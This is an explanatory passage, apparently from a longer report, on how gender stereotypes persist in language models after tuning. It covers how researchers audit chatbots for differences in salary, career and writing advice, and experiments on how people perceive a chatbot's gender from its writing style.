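A second test, which used sentences about people in various occupations and changed only the pronoun, gave different results. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference for "he" or "she", and among the 16 models, six leaned male, four leaned female and six showed no clear preference. A model that favoured "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers could still get a neutral overall score. This can't fully explain ArmoRM-8B's result, because its scores for the two pronouns also differed very little within single occupations. The results also changed with the wording of the instructions, so it would be unwise to rely on either test alone.

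We also don't know how much these preferences affect finished chatbots. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested the reward models directly and did not use them to train a chatbot. Elle (2025) also found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. This makes the risk more credible but doesn't tell us how large the effect on chatbots is.

In an OpenAI study, by contrast, Eloundou and colleagues compared four of the company's models before and after this last stage of training, and found that stereotyped differences between replies to users with male and female names became about 3 to 12 times smaller. One example used the question "What is 44:4". Before the training, GPT-4o mini described it to "Melissa" as a ratio of adults to infants, and to "Anthony" as something to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, it gave both of them the answer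 that 44 divided by 4 is 11. A single pair of replies proves little, but it shows how better answers can remove a stereotype, because the right answer to a division is the same for every user.

These findings are compatible because a chatbot can treat its users alike and still stereotype other people. OpenAI tested whether a chatbot treats users named Melissa and Anthony differently, while the reward model tests compared scores for statements about other people.

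### Why the associations survive

Tuning works best on stereotypes that are visible in a single reply. If a chatbot writes that women are too emotional to lead, a rater can mark the reply down, and the model learns not to write such things. If it writes a story about a nurse named Sarah, the rater has no reason to mark it down, because many nurses are named Sarah. The stereotype is visible only across many stories, when nearly all the nurses are women. Raters judge a couple of replies at a time, so their choices do little to change the underlying association.

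Hafner describes the result as models that have learned not to "say the quiet part out loud". With two colleagues, Hafner tested 16 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, and found that all of them treated gender as two fixed biological categories. They completed "The person that has testosterone is" with a man. Mistral and Llama models often gave "nonbinary" or "genderqueer" a lower probability than random words such as "windshield". In the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, Banaji, a psychologist known for her work on implicit bias, similarly compares the models to people, seeing in them a less accessible, implicit system with an explicit one laid over it. The comparison is useful, but the implicit association may be only a difference in probabilities rather than a hidden opinion about women.

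The clearest demonstration comes from *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, in which Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to begin a story about a character with a given occupation. They prompted each model 75 times for each of 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. This reversed the earlier male bias. GPT-2 XL, which predates this kind of tuning, had written male protagonists in 82 per cent of its stories.

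Yet when Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most female to most male, the order still resembled the one people gave when they rated how masculine each job seemed. For all ten models, the ranking was closer to those ratings than to the real proportions of women and men in American jobs, though the difference was sometimes small. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, GPT-4o's ranking scored 0.57 against the ratings and 0.54 against the employment figures.

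Compared with GPT-2 XL, GPT-4o in effect adds women to every occupation without changing which ones are treated as women's work. Chen and colleagues suggest that tuning caused the increase. This is plausible, but comparing the two models can't establish it because they also differ greatly in size and training text.

### Stereotypes in a model's reasoning

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to correct a first association. The evidence that this reduces stereotyping is mixed. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a written version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how readily people connect a group with an idea. Turning reasoning on reduced the measured bias by as much as 91 per cent in some settings, but the effect varied with the model and the kind of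 stereotype. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models and found no significant reduction from step-by-step reasoning. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because 91 per cent is a best case, but reasoning models may still produce stereotypes.

Researchers including Calvin Lai and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, November 2026) have also begun to look for stereotypes in the reasoning itself. One possible measure is the number of tokens in the reasoning. The idea comes from the human version of the association test, in which people take longer to sort words when the pairing goes against their associations. If a model wrote 200 tokens when it had to pair women with nursing and 300 when it had to pair them with engineering (invented numbers again), the extra 100 might show that the second pairing took more effort.

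This reading assumes that the number of tokens a model writes measures effort, as response time does in people. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) supports the comparison. On problems that require finding the best explanation for something, models tended to write more on the items that took people longer, even after the analysis accounted for question length. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between tokens and response times on tasks with made-up words, although OpenAI's o4-mini showed some relationship.

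The length of a model's reasoning can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), three models wrote more as puzzles got harder, but past a certain point they wrote less, even though they were failing and had plenty of tokens left. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that the length of a model's reasoning about mazes depended on how much a maze differed from those in its training, not on how hard it was to solve. If the same is true of stereotypes, the extra 100 tokens might only mean that sentences about female engineers are less common in the training text. That would still reflect the stereotype, but it wouldn't show that the model had to overcome a belief.

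Some evidence supports the idea that longer reasoning can reflect a struggle with a stereotype. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models form a guess as soon as they read a question, and that a conflict between this guess and their later reasoning triggers redundant steps. A stereotype could act as such a guess. But a model might also use 100 extra tokens to state that women can be engineers, and a token count would not distinguish this from a struggle. Researchers therefore have to read the reasoning as well as measure its length, and then check whether the final answer is any different.

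## How are chatbots tested for gender stereotypes, and what do the tests find?

In an audit, researchers send prepared prompts to a chatbot and score its replies for bias. A woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request can't tell whether a man with the same CV would get a higher figure. An auditor can send the woman's request and the man's request many times each and compare the answers.

### How an audit works

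To test whether Emma, the broadband company's chatbot, treats Sarah and Daniel differently, an auditor can write paired prompts that differ only in the name, such as "I'm Sarah. My connection drops every evening. What should I do?" and the same message from Daniel. If Sarah's message were also longer or more polite, the auditor couldn't tell which difference had changed the reply. She should also use several names for each gender, because a name can suggest age, social class or ethnicity too.

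She then sends each prompt many times, each time in a new conversation. Because a chatbot's wording is partly random, two replies to Sarah may differ as much as a reply to Sarah and one to Daniel.

To score the replies, an auditor needs a rule set in advance, for example "the reply suggests asking someone else for help". Software can apply simple rules, such as counting words or extracting a salary figure. People are better at noticing condescension, but they are slow, so many auditors use a second language model as a judge, which can score hundreds of thousands of replies.

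Model judges can over-report stereotypes. In OpenAI's 2024 study of how ChatGPT responds to users' names, Eloundou and colleagues at first told the judge which reply had gone to a woman and which to a man. The judge then called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when the researchers swapped the labels. The researchers solved much of this by hiding the labels and asking the judge which reply a stereotype would assign to a woman, and they also showed it every pair in both orders. After these changes, its ratings closely matched those of human raters for gender stereotypes, but less well for racial ones.

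### Telling a gap from chance

When the score is a yes or a no, the auditor can subtract one rate from the other:

*d* = *p*(women) − *p*(men)

Here *p* is the share of replies that meet the rule. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how precise the result is. With *n* replies for each gender, it is approximately:

*d* ± 1.96 × √[ *p*(women) × (1 − *p*(women)) / *n* + *p*(men) × (1 − *p*(men)) / *n* ]

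Suppose Emma tells Sarah to ask someone else for help in 36 of 200 replies (18 per cent) and tells Daniel to do so in 20 of 200 (10 per cent). The gap is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 15 points. The auditor can be fairly confident that Emma treats the two names differently, but not that the difference is large. If the rates were the same but there were only 50 replies for each name, the interval would run from about −5 to 21 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

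The auditor can also compare two batches of replies to Sarah. If 20 of the first hundred replies and 16 of the second hundred tell her to ask for help, the rate has changed by 4 percentage points with the same prompt. A 4-point gap between Sarah and Daniel in samples of that size would therefore be very weak evidence that the chatbot treats them differently.

Even with two hundred replies to one question, an auditor learns only about that question. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When a user asked for five ECE projects, the mix of education and engineering projects depended on the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference between the names disappeared. A good audit therefore covers many prompts and checks whether the gap tends to go in the same direction across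 them.

OpenAI's study used a different formula, because its judge compared pairs of replies. If a chatbot answers the ECE question with education half the time and engineering half the time, whatever the user's name, then in a quarter of random pairs the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the reverse will happen. The researchers subtracted the second rate from the first, which in this case correctly gives zero.

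By this measure, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1 per cent of pairs for a random sample of English prompts. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks. On requests to write a story, it was above 2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, while the other models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. The researchers found no significant gender difference in the accuracy or clarity of the replies. These results are reassuring, but the 0.1 per cent figure averages all kinds of request, including many that leave no room for a stereotype.

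### Advice about careers and pay

Salary advice is easy to audit because it can be measured as a number. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent language models 86,000 queries about job negotiations. In the first 6,000, the user stated a gender, an age and one of three occupations, then made an open-ended request for advice. The models recommended $2,408 more to men on average (confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720).

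The other 80,000 queries indicated gender only through first names and matching pronouns. Born and colleagues sent 20,000 to each of four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four recommended higher salaries for men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. The average gap of $5,820 therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers included, and they rightly put more weight on the gap's direction than on its size.

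The gaps were modest compared with the overall variation in recommendations, at 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, so many women would have received a higher figure than many men. An individual user could not have noticed the gap.

The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate for. The table shows some of the largest gender differences as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank the item higher for women than for men, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

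| Item to negotiate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

With 25 comparisons, at least one is likely to look significant by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter threshold, which 24 items still passed. To check whether the pattern matched a stereotype, they asked 500 American adults how strongly each item suggested a traditional breadwinner or a traditional caregiver. The more an item suggested caregiving, the less the models prioritised it for men (correlation −0.71), even though none of the prompts mentioned children.

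An audit from the previous year found that changing two letters in a prompt changed the salary advice by $120,000 a year (TNW, 2025). That figure came from a single pair of replies, and the averages in Born and colleagues' study suggest that it was extreme. More usefully, the audit found that the gap was largest in law and medicine and almost absent in the social sciences, so testing only one profession could have revealed a serious problem or none.

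Teenagers seem to get similar advice. Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026), a Finnish news report, describes a test of ChatGPT 5.3 that Plan International, a children's rights organisation, published in October 2026. ChatGPT suggested careers such as nursing and childcare to users who identified as girls, and careers such as medicine and firefighting to boys. It also encouraged boys to ask for higher pay. For weight control, it more often recommended light exercise such as walking and dancing to girls, and strength training and competitive sport to boys. Europa Press' *La IA aconseja música a las chicas y deporte a los chicos* (2026) adds that when teenagers in a test told ChatGPT they felt "sad and useless", it suggested music to the girls and sport to the boys. In a survey of about a hundred young people for the same project, more than half said they used AI for emotional support.

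The testers sensibly used private browsing so that earlier conversations couldn't affect the replies. But Demokraatti doesn't report the number of prompts or repeated runs, or any rates, so we can't calculate an interval like the one for Emma. The finding on pay is credible mainly because it agrees with Born and colleagues' much larger audit. There is less evidence to support the findings on exercise and mood.

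The communications consultancy LLYC found a similar pattern in *Illusion of Equality* (2026), its report on advice to young people. Jagielnicka's *AI's Advice to Women?* (2026) summarises the report's analysis of nearly 10,000 recommendations from five models. The models steered young women towards the social sciences and healthcare three times as often as young men. They also tended to speak to young men as a coach would, with instructions such as "do" and "go", and to young women as a friend would. Tone is harder to score than a career or a salary, so the last result depends more on the scorers' judgment.

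### When only the writing style differs

Tests that swap names can't detect a bias that depends on how people write. Van Koevering and Field (2026), of Johns Hopkins University, tested for such a bias in *It's How You Ask*. They took 427 real requests for workplace documents from a public collection of chats: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. They then had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two styles.

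One version added features that linguists have found more often in women's English: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" in place of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". In a request for a sailing instructor's cover letter, the user wondered whether "maybe we could work together to sort of polish up" the letter. The other version removed these features, so the same request became "Compose an opening cover letter".

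The researchers sent both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small version of Llama 3, and used software to score the replies. The woman-associated requests generally produced documents with shorter words and simpler sentences, most clearly for emails and job applications. GPT-4's documents were also less formal when the request was in the woman-associated style. On a formality scale that compares noun-like with verb-like words, its emails averaged 60.2 for that style and 63.1 for the other, and its job applications averaged 66.0 and 67.7. For resignation letters, the paper's text reports a significant difference in formality, but its table of averages reports none. Either result would be weak evidence because there were only 27 letters.

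A plainer email isn't necessarily worse, and there is little evidence for the worry that colleagues will think less of the person who sends it. GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of documents it had written and judged which author seemed more competent. It called 67 pairs a tie, chose the man-associated version in 25 and the woman-associated version in 11, and gave an unusable answer for the other two. In Human Resources Director's *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026), Van Koevering says the AI chose the man-associated version "most of the time", but for competence this is true only if the ties are excluded.

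The results might also arise without stereotyping if chatbots mirror the style of a request, answering a chatty one in a chatty style. Van Koevering and Field tested this by measuring how well the complexity of each request predicted the complexity of the reply. Request complexity explained at most 34 per cent of the variation, and usually much less. The researchers conclude that mirroring can't account for the results.

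This argument is weaker than it looks. The 34 per cent refers to variation among all the replies, much of which presumably comes from the tasks, since a job application and a complaint about a homework grade will differ however the user writes. The gap between the two styles is a small part of that variation, so mirroring could explain only 3 per cent of the total and still explain the whole gap. The other check, on whether the replies had simply copied hedges, tag questions and similar wording from the requests, is more convincing. Copying explained only part of the difference, and on only a few of the measures.

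The woman-associated versions of the requests also seemed less realistic. People rated them 3.35 out of 5 for realism on average, compared with 4.33 for the man-associated versions and 4.37 for genuine requests. Genuine requests rarely contain so many of these features. In the collection the researchers used, about 5 per cent had hedges and fewer than 1 per cent had tag questions. Some of the effect may therefore come from the models reacting to awkward prompts.

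When the researchers added "Sign off as" followed by a woman's or a man's name, none of the complexity scores changed significantly. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat writing style as a proxy for gender. But if a model were inferring that the user was a woman and then stereotyping her, a woman's name should have had some effect too. It seems more likely that the models respond to the style itself. Van Koevering told Human Resources Director that slang or British spelling might also change the replies. Women could still get plainer documents more often than men if they more often write in the style that produces them, but stereotyping by the model wouldn't be the cause.

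### Stories and messages

Researchers audit chatbots' stories to see how the chatbots describe other people. A University of Washington study (2026) prompted six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for children's stories about animals and collected 23,800 replies. Of the characters, 57 per cent had no gender or a neutral one, 41 per cent were male and 2 per cent were female. Males therefore made up about 95 per cent of the characters that were either male or female.

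Chen and colleagues' stories about people in various occupations had leaned the other way, towards women. Melanie Walsh, the senior author of the animal study, thinks that companies have made their models use neutral language to avoid bias in ambiguous cases, and have "basically erased female animal characters" as a result. She calls this a hypothesis, because outsiders can't see how the companies trained the models. It would explain why a correction for human characters didn't carry over to animals. The scoring rule also matters. An audit that only counted how often models avoided assuming a gender would have scored the 57 per cent as a success and might have missed the lack of female animals.

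A story can stereotype its characters even when it has as many women as men. *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026) examined replies to 112 story prompts submitted to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. Men in the stories tended to have plans and ambitions, while women tended to have feelings, relationships and people to care for. Counting words would probably miss this pattern, so it helps to have people read the stories.

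People can read only a limited number of stories, which makes the results less precise. Suppose that 112 stories were split evenly between male and female characters, and that 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women had a career plan. The confidence interval for that 20-point gap would run from about 2 to 38 points. An audit of this size can detect a strong stereotype, but it can't measure one precisely or compare four chatbots. *Laissez-Faire Harms*, by Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, analysed 500,000 texts from five models. That is enough to detect rare patterns, but the models, which included GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

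Messages show a similar division between feeling and action. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differed in gender and had a judge model score the persuasive language in the replies. The female versions tended to produce more affectionate, polite and relationship-focused wording. This warmth is part of the traditional stereotype of women, but such a message would not look offensive on its own.

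### Why audits disagree

OpenAI found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than one pair in a thousand, while Born and colleagues found a pay gap in every model they tested. Both results can be true because OpenAI averaged over all kinds of requests and counted only pairs that a judge considered harmful, whereas Born and colleagues chose one task in which gender was likely to matter and measured the average gap in dollars. If a chatbot recommended a salary of $150,000 to a man and $147,600 to a woman, a judge might reasonably see no stereotype in that pair, and the gap would become clear only over thousands of pairs.

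The results also depend on how a prompt conveys gender. Names had no effect in the Johns Hopkins study but clearly affected salary advice. In the salary study, the name and pronouns belonged to the candidate whose pay was in question, so a stereotype about women's pay or priorities could affect the answer. In the Johns Hopkins study, the name was only a signature. The scores measured how complex the writing was, so they would not show whether a model described Sarah and Daniel differently in equally complex letters.

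Open-ended requests usually leave more room for stereotypes than direct questions do. A chatbot asked whether women are worse negotiators than men will probably say no, even if it suggests lower salary targets to women than to men. The University of Edinburgh's *Gendered by Design* points out that some standard tests are simplistic or contrived and that nearly all of them are in English. A model could do well on such a test and still produce stereotypes in ordinary conversations or in other languages.

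A model used as the judge can overcount or undercount stereotypes. OpenAI's judge was too sensitive until the researchers hid the labels. A judge could also be too lenient, because it was trained on text similar to the chatbot's and may treat a stereotyped reply as normal. This risk is greatest when a model scores its own replies, as GPT-4 did in the Johns Hopkins study. Auditors can limit these errors by having people score a sample of the replies and checking that their scores agree with the judge's, as OpenAI did.

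Finally, audits go out of date. The Johns Hopkins paper appeared in August 2026 but tested GPT-4, from 2023, and three freely available models from 2023 and 2024. Its results may not hold for the chatbots people use at work now. But newer models are not always better. In the study of persuasive language, the gender gap in messages was significantly larger for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.1, and Born and colleagues found pay gaps in models much newer than those in OpenAI's study.

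### Stereotype or useful tailoring?

An audit can show that a chatbot treats women and men differently, but it can't show whether the difference is justified. Some differences clearly are. For example, the acne drug isotretinoin can cause serious birth defects, so a chatbot that explains the drug should warn anyone who could become pregnant. If an auditor found this warning more often in replies to women, it would be odd to call that difference a stereotype.

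Even here, a name is a poor basis for the decision. Some women can't become pregnant, some people with men's names can, and the person asking may be a father whose daughter has the prescription. The chatbot can avoid the problem by giving everyone the warning with the condition "if you could become pregnant". A man would have to read one extra sentence, but leaving the warning out could cause serious harm.

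The same reasoning applies to the eating disorder warnings in Plan International's test. According to Demokraatti, ChatGPT sometimes warned girls about eating disorders when they asked about managing their weight, but never warned boys. Boys develop eating disorders too, and the researchers worry that the difference reinforces the false idea that these disorders mainly concern girls. One could defend the difference as tailoring, since girls are more likely to develop an eating disorder. The warning was probably good advice for girls, but leaving it out for boys was a mistake, which an auditor who looked only at the replies to girls would have missed.

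Job advice is harder to judge because it depends on what people want. If women on average care more about flexible hours, a chatbot that mentions them first to women may be giving more women what they want. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this argument for personalisation in some contexts, but point out that a name is not a reliable guide to a person's gender or background. Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about her own preferences is statistical discrimination, even when the average is accurate. They add that the preferences partly reflect the conditions women face at work, and cite research in which men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms differed less once people saw the long-term cost to their pay.

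The argument is strongest for salary targets. Two candidates with the same qualifications who are applying for the same job presumably both want to be paid properly, so different preferences wouldn't justify different advice. If a chatbot suggests a lower figure to a woman because employers sometimes react badly when women bargain hard, it should explain this so that she can decide whether to take the risk.

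The case is less clear for flexible hours and parental leave, since a woman may welcome the suggestion. But instead of guessing, the chatbot can ask what matters to the user or give everyone the same list. A man with a new baby might welcome the suggestion of parental leave too.

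## When do people perceive a gender in a chatbot's words?

A user sees far fewer replies than the thousands an auditor can compare. Suppose the broadband company removed the chatbot's name, Emma, and its remarks about a husband, leaving Sarah only its writing style to judge by. In October 2026, Fadaei and colleagues tested whether people still perceive a gender in such a case, using 1,060 adults chosen to resemble the US population.

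Each participant had five three-minute text chats with a language model. After each chat, they rated how masculine or feminine the model had seemed and explained why. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI and that their task was to judge its gender, but they weren't allowed to ask about it. Chats averaged between five and six short exchanges. The researchers kept 5,264 chats for the analysis.

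Hidden instructions told the model to adapt its tone, wording and style to a number from 0, for very masculine language, to 6, for very feminine language. They gave no examples, so the style depended on the model's own associations with masculine and feminine writing. For each chat, the software randomly picked the number and a topic (sport, relationships, commuting or nothing in particular). Each participant talked to one model throughout, either GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5.

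### How much of the instruction came through

Participants rated the chats on the same scale of 0 to 6, where 3 meant "neither masculine nor feminine".

| Language the model had to use | Number in the instructions | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Very masculine | 0 | 1.76 |
| Moderately masculine | 1 | 1.98 |
| Slightly masculine | 2 | 2.27 |
| Neither masculine nor feminine | 3 | 2.73 |
| Slightly feminine | 4 | 3.52 |
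| Moderately feminine | 5 | 3.88 |
| Very feminine | 6 | 4.27 |

The average rating rose at every step, so the models could convey a gender through writing alone, and people could recognise it. But the average ratings stayed much closer to the middle than the instructions did, covering only two and a half points compared with six. On average, people rated the "very feminine" chats as little more than slightly feminine.

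The scale probably explains part of this. Ratings stop at 6, so disagreement about a very feminine chat pulls its average down. Participants did disagree, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points at every level. At least half of the ratings for the very feminine chats were 5 or 6, so a minority of much lower ratings must have brought the average down to 4.27.

Some participants may also have held back, since several expressed reluctance in their explanations to assume a gender or rely on stereotypes. Fadaei and colleagues note that people may also understand "slightly" and "very" differently. The narrow range therefore doesn't show that the models fell short of their instructions, as there is no correct level of femininity to compare a three-minute chat about commuting against.

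The results also varied by model. With masculine instructions, people generally rated GPT-5.5 as less masculine than the other two models. With feminine instructions, they rated Mistral as the most feminine. The same persona could therefore seem clearly female on one model and barely female on another.

### What people took as signs of gender

The transcripts and explanations give some idea of what people were reacting to. With feminine instructions, the models wrote longer replies, used "aww" and "oooh", and called people "sweetie" and "darling". With masculine instructions, they wrote shorter, more direct replies. One participant described a Claude chatbot as "like a teen girl", and another called a Mistral one a "gym bro". Someone rated GPT-5.5 slightly feminine because of a single word, "honey".

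Some people found the feminine style warm or cheerful, while others found it annoying or felt that it treated them like children. Some described the masculine style as logical and others as rude. A participant who rates a chat as very feminine has recognised a style, but may still dislike it or think that few women write that way. The rating also doesn't show whether they would find the chatbot more or less credible.

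Perceived gender depended on the topic of conversation as well as the style. When the three models were given masculine instructions, all of them seemed most masculine in chats about sport and least masculine in chats about relationships, with commuting and free conversation in between. The differences between topics mostly narrowed towards the feminine end of the scale, perhaps because a chatbot that calls people "darling" seems feminine whatever the topic.

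What a chatbot talked about could even outweigh its style. One participant rated a chatbot with "very feminine" instructions as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts and sounded "like my husband or brother". Others noticed that they were making such associations. One woman who had taken football as a sign of masculinity added that she had watched a game herself the day before.

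These examples can't show how often each sign mattered, because the researchers selected them as illustrations and didn't count them. The models also changed many features at once. A chat with "sweetie" was probably also longer and more emotional than one without it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these features.

### Do single features matter?

Linguists have found many small differences between the ways women and men write, and readers could take some of them as cues to a chatbot's gender. *Unpacking the black box*, by Mou, Xu and Xia, reviews research in which women used more intensifiers (words such as "very") and referred more often to emotions, while men gave more orders and mentioned numbers more often. Other studies associate emoticons with women and correcting people's words with men. These differences are averages, and many individuals don't fit them.

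The cues also depend on whom a person is writing to. Mou and colleagues showed 245 people transcripts of chats and asked them to guess the gender of a human writer. They guessed correctly 69 per cent of the time when the writer was chatting with another person, but only 43 per cent of the time, worse than chance, when the writer was chatting with Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice. People apparently write differently to a chatbot, and the usual cues become misleading or disappear.

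Prakash (2024), in the master's thesis *Gender Perceptions in chatbots*, tested whether such features affect a chatbot's perceived gender by changing one at a time and keeping the rest of the conversation the same. The thesis compared three versions of a chatbot that talked about travel. The plain version might respond to a user's chosen destination with "Interesting. That appears to be a suitable vacation spot." Another version added intensifiers ("So interesting"), and a third added emotional words ("Oh, wonderful!"). Each of the 92 people in the analysis used one version and rated how feminine it was on a scale from 1 to 7.

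The average was 3.3 for the plain chatbot, 4.2 for the one with intensifiers and 3.7 for the emotional one. Both averages were higher than the plain chatbot's, as one would expect if the added words made a chatbot seem feminine, but the differences were not statistically significant. With about 30 people per version, the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of intensifiers runs from roughly −0.1 to 1.9 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to large.

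Another problem was that only about half of the people who started a conversation with the emotional chatbot finished it, compared with about four in five for the other versions, and those who finished may have been the ones who didn't mind its manner. Participants also couldn't reliably identify the added words. When Prakash asked which features of the language had stood out, 11 people picked intensifiers for the chatbot that was full of them, and 15 picked them for the emotional one. That mistake is understandable, because the emotional chatbot used phrases like "such a delightful destination", in which "such" is an intensifier.

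The wording of the question can also change the answer. Women rated the chatbot with intensifiers higher than men did on traditionally feminine traits such as warmth and gentleness (5.6 against 4.2 on average). But when asked directly how feminine it was, men rated it higher (4.7 against 3.6). The comparison included only 15 women and 16 men, so neither difference is strong evidence, but users can apparently see a chatbot as warm without seeing it as a woman.

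### Three ways to say that a deadline has passed

A whole style of writing gives users more cues to a chatbot's gender than a few added words. For *It seemed like an annoying woman*, Vanderlyn, Weber and colleagues (2021) wrote three sets of replies with identical information for a chatbot that told students about exam registration. If a student had missed the deadline, the empathetic version began, "I'm really sorry". The matter-of-fact version began, "You have to pay attention to registration deadlines!" The impersonal version avoided "I" and "you" and stated that the office did not accept late registrations.

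The researchers recruited 129 people in the United States to play the student. After removing duplicates and bad-faith responses, they kept 127, about 40 for each version. The chatbot had no name or picture. Participants then answered the question "If you had to assign a gender to the chatbot, what would it be?" by choosing male, female or genderless. Two thirds, 85 people, chose genderless.

The other 42 people's answers varied with the chatbot's style. Of the 12 people who gave the impersonal chatbot a gender, 10 chose male. About 35 per cent of the empathetic chatbot's users gave it their own gender, and 5 per cent gave it the opposite one. Answers about the matter-of-fact chatbot showed no clear pattern. Six people explained their answer by its rude or nagging manner; three chose male and three chose female. The paper's title comes from a woman who found the chatbot "bossy and rude".

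Vanderlyn and colleagues suggest that an empathetic style with no explicit gender lets users project their own gender onto the chatbot, which may help to avoid negative stereotypes. Their main result comes from only about 17 people, though an earlier trial with 12 students showed the same tendency. The larger experiment by Fadaei and colleagues doesn't support the idea. If users projected their own gender, women should have rated the chatbots as more feminine than men did. Instead, the two groups gave similar ratings at both ends of the scale, and in the middle women rated the chatbots as slightly more masculine. For the neutral instructions, this difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), so it may also be unreliable, but it is the opposite of what projection would produce.

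The results of the two experiments also seem to conflict on warmth, which people read as feminine in one and as their own gender in the other. The wording of the replies may explain this. A man can easily imagine another man in a university office saying "I'm really sorry", but probably not calling a student "sweetie". If so, people can read ordinary politeness as coming from either gender, and only a more exaggerated style suggests a woman.

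### Is the default male?

Fadaei and colleagues found that even when models were instructed to sound neither masculine nor feminine, people rated them 2.73 on average, slightly to the masculine side of neutral (3). The margin of error is about 0.1, so this is unlikely to be chance. The difference is small, though, and the median rating was exactly 3. If average ratings changed evenly between the levels in the table, a chatbot would have to write about a third of the way towards "slightly feminine" before people rated it neutral.

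The figure of 2.73 doesn't show what gender people perceive in an ordinary chatbot, because every condition in the experiment gave the model instructions about gender. A model told to avoid feminine language may drop friendly phrases it would normally use, and people may then read what remains as masculine, as they did with the impersonal exam chatbot. The rules also banned emojis in every chat, which removed another possible feminine cue.

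*ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) provides more direct evidence about an ordinary chatbot, from five studies with a total of 1,552 people. In one study, participants watched a video of about a minute in which ChatGPT answered a question, wrote an email, helped with code or summarised an article. When they had to choose between male and female, 75 per cent chose male.

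In another study, 400 people read a one-sentence description of ChatGPT as a chatbot and gave it a human first name. Of the names that participants considered male or female, 81 per cent were male. The most popular was Chad, so people may simply have wanted a name that sounded like "chat". When Wong and Kim removed every name beginning with "Ch", 78 per cent were still male.

Wong and Kim consider two explanations for why people tend to perceive ChatGPT as male. People may take anything ambiguous for male, as they tend to do when they see a face in an electrical socket. Or they may associate ChatGPT's abilities with men because competence is part of the male stereotype. If the second explanation is right, ChatGPT should seem more female when it does something people associate with women. To test this, Wong and Kim showed some participants a video of ChatGPT giving a user emotional support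 and others a video of it summarising text. Only 31 per cent of those who saw the emotional support leaned towards male, reversing the usual pattern.

The paper probably has the scale labels for this last study the wrong way round. It prints the eight-point scale as running from "definitely female" at 1 to "definitely male" at 8, so the average of 4.8 for emotional support would lean male, the opposite of the stated result. The study with the four videos used the same scale, and its average agrees with the 75 per cent who chose male only if the labels are swapped. The reversal in perceived gender is therefore likely to be real, but it depends on one comparison between two videos. Those videos differed in both task and wording, so we can't tell which made ChatGPT seem female.

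The reversal supports the stereotype explanation but doesn't rule out a general male default. People who named ChatGPT after reading one sentence hadn't seen it do anything, though many probably knew its reputation. Any such default doesn't extend to every chatbot. Participants in Prakash's study gave the travel chatbots 33 male names, 31 female names and 28 that were neither. A friendly conversation about holidays may suggest a man less strongly than a coding demonstration does.

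### Do people think about gender unless someone asks?

In all of these studies, people answered questions about the chatbot's gender, and the options offered strongly affected their answers. When Wong and Kim added a "neutral" option in a further study, 93 per cent of participants chose it and the other 7 per cent chose male. This fits a slight male lean, but it also suggests that most of the people who chose male in the two-way question would have preferred not to give ChatGPT a gender.

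Some participants may choose "neutral" because it seems the sensible answer for a machine, while still thinking of the chatbot as a man. Asking for a name avoids this problem but can overstate how many users perceive a gender, because most common English first names belong to one gender. The true share probably lies between the results of the two methods. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, its researcher Ashley Martin found that people assumed an object was a "he" or a "she" even when it had a name meant to sound neutral, such as Miuu.

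Interviews can show what people think before they see a list of options. For *Beyond or within the binary?*, Lai and Tang (2026) interviewed 12 young people in China who used chatbots daily. The interviewees associated a logical or lecturing tone with men and a patient, comforting tone with women. One described DeepSeek as a science and engineering "guy" and Kimi, another Chinese chatbot, as a liberal arts "girl", and admitted that this was his own stereotype.

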